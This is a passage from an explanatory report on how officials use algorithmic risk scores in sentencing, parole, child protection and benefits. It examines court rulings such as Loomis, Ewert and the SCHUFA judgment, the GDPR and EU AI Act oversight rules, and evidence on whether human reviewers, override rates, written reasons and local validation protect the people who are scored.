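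Riley's interviews show how staff can shape a score, but not how often they do. She recruited the first group largely from places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations, and officers who bend the rules may be either more or less willing than others to talk about it.

### Conditions that affect following

Different explanations fit different officials, and several can apply to the same person. The table lists the conditions that should matter most. The ratings show how directly researchers have tested each condition on officials making real decisions.

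| Condition | Expected direction | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy workload | More following, especially by officials who have not read the file | Weak. Judges report this in interviews, but those accounts cannot show how much workload changes decisions. |
| Blame for leniency falls on the official | More harsh overrides, unless a lenient recommendation lets the official share the blame | Moderate. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the law recommended it, and Virginia's officers describe protecting themselves. Neither study measured blame directly. |
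| Disagreeing takes effort or permission | More following | Mixed. Paying laboratory participants to agree worked, and six in ten Virginia judges thought that having to give written reasons would increase alternative sentences. But Kentucky's judges often overrode recommendations with a two-word reason, and Allegheny's workers declined about a third of "mandatory" investigations. |
| The official has good independent information | Less following, and better correction of wrong scores | Moderate. Allegheny's workers and the admissions officers fit this, but neither study varied how much information people had. |
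| The official's job is insecure | More following of whatever superiors or voters are thought to want, which may not be the score | Weak. Immigration officers' lack of independence may explain why they accepted advice to detain, but no comparison isolates job security. |
| The recommended option is available | More following of lenient recommendations | Weak to moderate. Virginia's judges say so, and overrides in juvenile courts were common where places were scarce. |

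## Do legal limits and human review protect the person who is scored?

Most legal limits on risk scores allow officials to use a score but not to let it determine the outcome of a case. These limits protect people only if courts can tell when a score has determined the outcome and officials can tell when a score is wrong.

### A secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's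 history, when he ruled out probation. The two sentences added up to 11 years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis appealed on three grounds: he could not check the scores' accuracy because the developer kept its method secret, the scores described a group rather than him, and COMPAS used gender. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers printed in the report, even though he couldn't see how COMPAS weighted them. It accepted the use of gender because a tool that ignored it would misclassify both men and women.

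Under the limits they set, a judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A judge may consider the scores when deciding whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community, but they may not be "determinative". These two rules are hard to keep apart, since a person who cannot be supervised in the community will usually go to prison. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and the report must carry written cautions about the tool.

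"Determinative" sounds like a test for deference that asks whether the judge would have chosen a different sentence without the score. The justices largely accepted the judge's own answer, given after Loomis had challenged the sentence, that it "would have been exactly the same". He may have been right, but a judge defending a sentence has an obvious reason to say the score made no difference, and may not know how much it influenced him.

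Requiring independent reasons does not prevent a risk score from changing the outcome. Suppose a judge imprisons people when the reasons for prison add up to at least 6 on a private scale. The crime counts for 3, the criminal record for 2 and a high risk score for 2, which makes 7. Without the score, the total would be 5 and the defendant would get probation. The judge can still honestly cite the crime and the record as reasons for prison, and each counts at least as much as the score.

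Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The judge in the example did both. If judges were strictly barred from letting a score change the outcome, there would be little reason to show it to them.

### A prison service that had not tested its tools

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The tools' results had affected decisions about his security level, parole and escorted absences. The Métis are one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible.

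In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken this duty. The service had known of the concern since 2000 but had done no research on whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. Two judges disagreed because they read the law as covering only the accuracy of records, such as a prisoner's age and convictions.

The most useful part of the ruling is its change to what must be proved. A lower court had required evidence that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous prisoners, which a prisoner could hardly produce from his cell. The Supreme Court asked instead whether the service had done enough to check. Wisconsin's justices had faced a similar gap in evidence, since nobody had validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, but they required only that reports mention it.

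Ewert's victory was limited. He won a declaration that the service had broken the law, and the service had to do the research if it wanted to keep using the tools. But his constitutional claims failed because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The case also took a very long time, as Matychuk notes in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*. According to the Yellowhead Institute, the service closed his complaint in 2005 with a promise to review its assessment tools. A judge in 2007 and an appeal court in 2008 relied on that promise to dismiss his case, but the service never finished the research.

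### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by a law that includes safeguards. Lawyers had long worried about the word "solely", according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. If any human involvement were enough to exempt a decision, an agency could avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result.

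The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with part of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score but called the weights a trade secret, and pointed out that its clients made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

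A benefit agency's fraud score could therefore count as a decision even if an official signs the letter. The agency would then need a law that authorises the scoring and gives claimants at least the right to human intervention, to put their side and to contest the result. But the regulation's preamble specifically mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something governments may authorise. The regulation also does not cover the work of police and prisons in preventing and punishing crime. A separate EU directive with a similar rule covers that work, so the SCHUFA judgment can guide those cases only by analogy. (The Dutch court that rejected the SyRI legislation relied on the right to private life instead.)

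Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judgment depends on the factual finding that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That rate of agreement is poor evidence of deference. Kentucky's judges rejected lenient recommendations more than half the time, so a court might conclude that the judges did not draw strongly on them, even though the recommendations changed decisions. US immigration officers accepted nearly all recommendations to detain, which would probably meet the test of drawing strongly on them, even though the officers would have detained most of those people anyway.

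The CJEU's test is still a sensible way to decide who gets an explanation. An agency can count how often officials follow a score, but it can seldom show what they would have done without it. An overly broad test does little harm, since it gives some people rights against a score that did not affect them, but an overly narrow one denies those rights to people whose outcomes depended on a score.

### What the AI Act adds

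The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban has applied since February 2025. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The Act classes most tools that predict reoffending from a person's record combined with other facts as "high-risk" and permits them under conditions. The high-risk category also includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, and systems that assess the risk posed by migrants.

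Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias. Agencies must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to apply to listed uses such as policing and benefits from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027.

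Even then, these duties may not apply to some of the most common tools. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, but not rules that people have written entirely by hand. A random forest like Pennsylvania's would clearly qualify as AI. It is less clear how a court would classify a short points scale whose weights someone took from a regression and then rounded.

Article 14 also addresses only part of the problem. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that Dutch civil servants were no more willing to follow an algorithm than a human expert, so a special warning about trusting computers may not change much. Article 14 does not mention selective adherence, which is believing a score more readily when it confirms a stereotype. Green and Chen's experiments suggest that this affects how people use scores, and an official who is fully aware of automation bias could still do it.

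### Can reviewers do what the law asks?

Human review is also becoming the standard safeguard in the United States. Spatola finds it in both the White House's national AI framework and new state legislation (*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, 2026).

Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen, thinks this is a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 such policies and argued that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty tools, because an agency can point to the human reviewer when someone objects and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan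 before the agency could adopt the tool.

Good evidence supports Green's doubts about reviewers. Dutch probation officers used OXREC for about seven years without noticing its swapped formulas, and about 90% of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the tool. The Ford School (2025) reports that Green told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, as does a bail judge with a few minutes per defendant.

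But "cannot" is too strong. In the Colorado child protection trial, workers who saw scores seem to have used them to make better decisions without simply following them. Allegheny County's hotline workers often compensated for scores that were too low, and a minority of the bail judges did better than the tool by using information it lacked. All of these people had useful information from outside the score, which an official with only the score and a box to tick would lack. These findings don't undermine Green's proposal, because he wants agencies to produce evidence like the Colorado trial.

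His claim about legitimacy is harder to test. The developer of COMPAS announced the Loomis judgment under the headline *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*, which suggests that legal limits can work as an endorsement. But human review did not keep two other tools in use. Although people made the final decisions in both places, Oregon dropped its child protection tool and the Dutch probation services paused OXREC after others had exposed problems with these tools or similar ones.

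A human reviewer does not necessarily help the person who was scored, either. New York City's judges usually refused unconditional release to people charged with violent felonies, even when the assessment recommended it.

### Warnings and written reasons

Written warnings are easy to add but probably offer little protection. Loomis's judge cited his scores despite the warning in the report. The state supreme court wrote more detailed cautions, but it upheld the sentence even though the judge had never seen them. Some of these cautions are also hard to apply. One is that COMPAS may rate too many minority offenders as high risk, but it gives no estimate of how many. A judge who responded by discounting a black defendant's score would be using race to decide a sentence.

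In a separate opinion, Justice Abrahamson argued that judges should discuss the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS in court, so that an appeal court would have something to review. Judges would need to understand the tool to do this, but Abrahamson reported that the justices got few answers when they asked the lawyers how it worked, after a majority of the justices had refused a brief from its developer.

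If officials must give reasons only when they override a score, as under the UK Home Office's rule, they may have an incentive to agree with it. Requiring reasons for following the score too would remove that incentive, but it could lead to harsher decisions where the advice is lenient. Kentucky's judges could follow a recommendation of release without explaining themselves, which may have helped make them more lenient. If they had to justify every release, some might go back to setting money bail.

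An alternative could be to require judges to give reasons for the more coercive choice, whatever the tool recommends. Nobody in the studies described here has tried this. Judges could satisfy the requirement with stock phrases, as they could under Kentucky's rule on overrides.

### Publishing override rates and testing tools locally

Published override rates are most useful when agencies break them down by type of recommendation and by race. A single overall rate for New York City would have hidden the judges' preference for strict recommendations in felony cases and the racial gap in harsh overrides. But publishing a rate can lead officials to treat it as a target. Wisconsin's corrections department predicts that staff will disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and staff in an office that disagreed in 25% might feel pressure to disagree less, even if they were right. Virginia's pretrial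 officers had a 15% limit on formal overrides, and some of them changed the answers that went into the tool instead.

An agency can't tell from its override rate how many decisions a score changed. To find out, it could withhold the score in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County did, and publish how decisions differed with and without it.

Local validation has the clearest evidence behind it, because it has repeatedly found problems, as it did with OXREC in the Netherlands. After the Ewert judgment, Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals with a History of Sexual Crimes* reported a test of two closely related tools on Indigenous and white men:

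| | AUC, Indigenous men | AUC, white men | Predicted rates for Indigenous men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R | 0.66 | 0.72 | Close to actual reoffending |
| Static-2002R | 0.61 | 0.72 | Too high |

The researchers supported using Static-99R for Indigenous men, but not Static-2002R. The result for Static-2002R comes from only 101 Indigenous men, so further research could reverse it. Static-99R is a revised version of one of Ewert's five tools, and the study did not test the other four. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2024) has since reported that the scale used to set prisoners' first security level also works for Indigenous men. Ewert had not challenged that scale, and the service was evaluating its own tool.

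Validation can miss errors for two reasons. It usually compares scores with arrest records, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai consider a biased measure. It also tests the tool as designed, not the software officials use. Researchers had tested OXREC on Dutch data, but the probation services then installed the wrong formulas. Recalculating a sample of live cases by hand would probably have exposed the mistake within days.

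### Contesting the inputs

A person who can see the facts behind a score can correct them, but needs the weights to know which corrections matter. The shoplifting defendant in the first section had 8 points on the new-arrest scale, which gave him a score of 5. If the court had recorded one of his two missed hearings by mistake, correcting the error would lower his points to 7 but leave his score at 5. If his pending charge had been dismissed, correcting the record would remove 3 points and lower his score to 4. His lawyer can work this out quickly because the PSA's weights are public. Loomis's lawyer could check all 21 answers and still not know which of them had made Loomis high risk.

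This remedy works only for mistakes that the scored person can recognise. People misclassified by OXREC could not have discovered the swapped formulas by checking their own answers. The remedy also has to work quickly. A bail hearing lasts a few minutes, and a California prisoner who disputes his automated score must raise it with the county that reported his record. Independent testing is a better way to find errors in the formula, because it does not depend on one prisoner pursuing a complaint for eighteen years.

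### Allowing only lenient uses

Governments could also use scores only to release people or offer them services. The Wisconsin justices approved of using COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, and Mayson argues that officials should respond to high risk with support where they can. Kentucky's experience suggests that lenient recommendations can work, at least for a while. This remedy is also attractive because it doesn't require anyone to spot a wrong score. Someone wrongly rated high risk would miss a benefit but would not lose their liberty because of the score.

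People who get no recommendation may still be harmed. Virginia's worksheet could only recommend leniency, but judges apparently took an empty recommendation box as a reason to be harsher. The state could withhold worksheets with an empty box, but judges who knew that everyone eligible had been scored would draw the same conclusion from a missing worksheet.

Lawmakers can also remove such a limit later. Louisiana now uses the TIGER risk score to deny prisoners parole hearings, though the score's creators meant it partly for directing services to prisoners.
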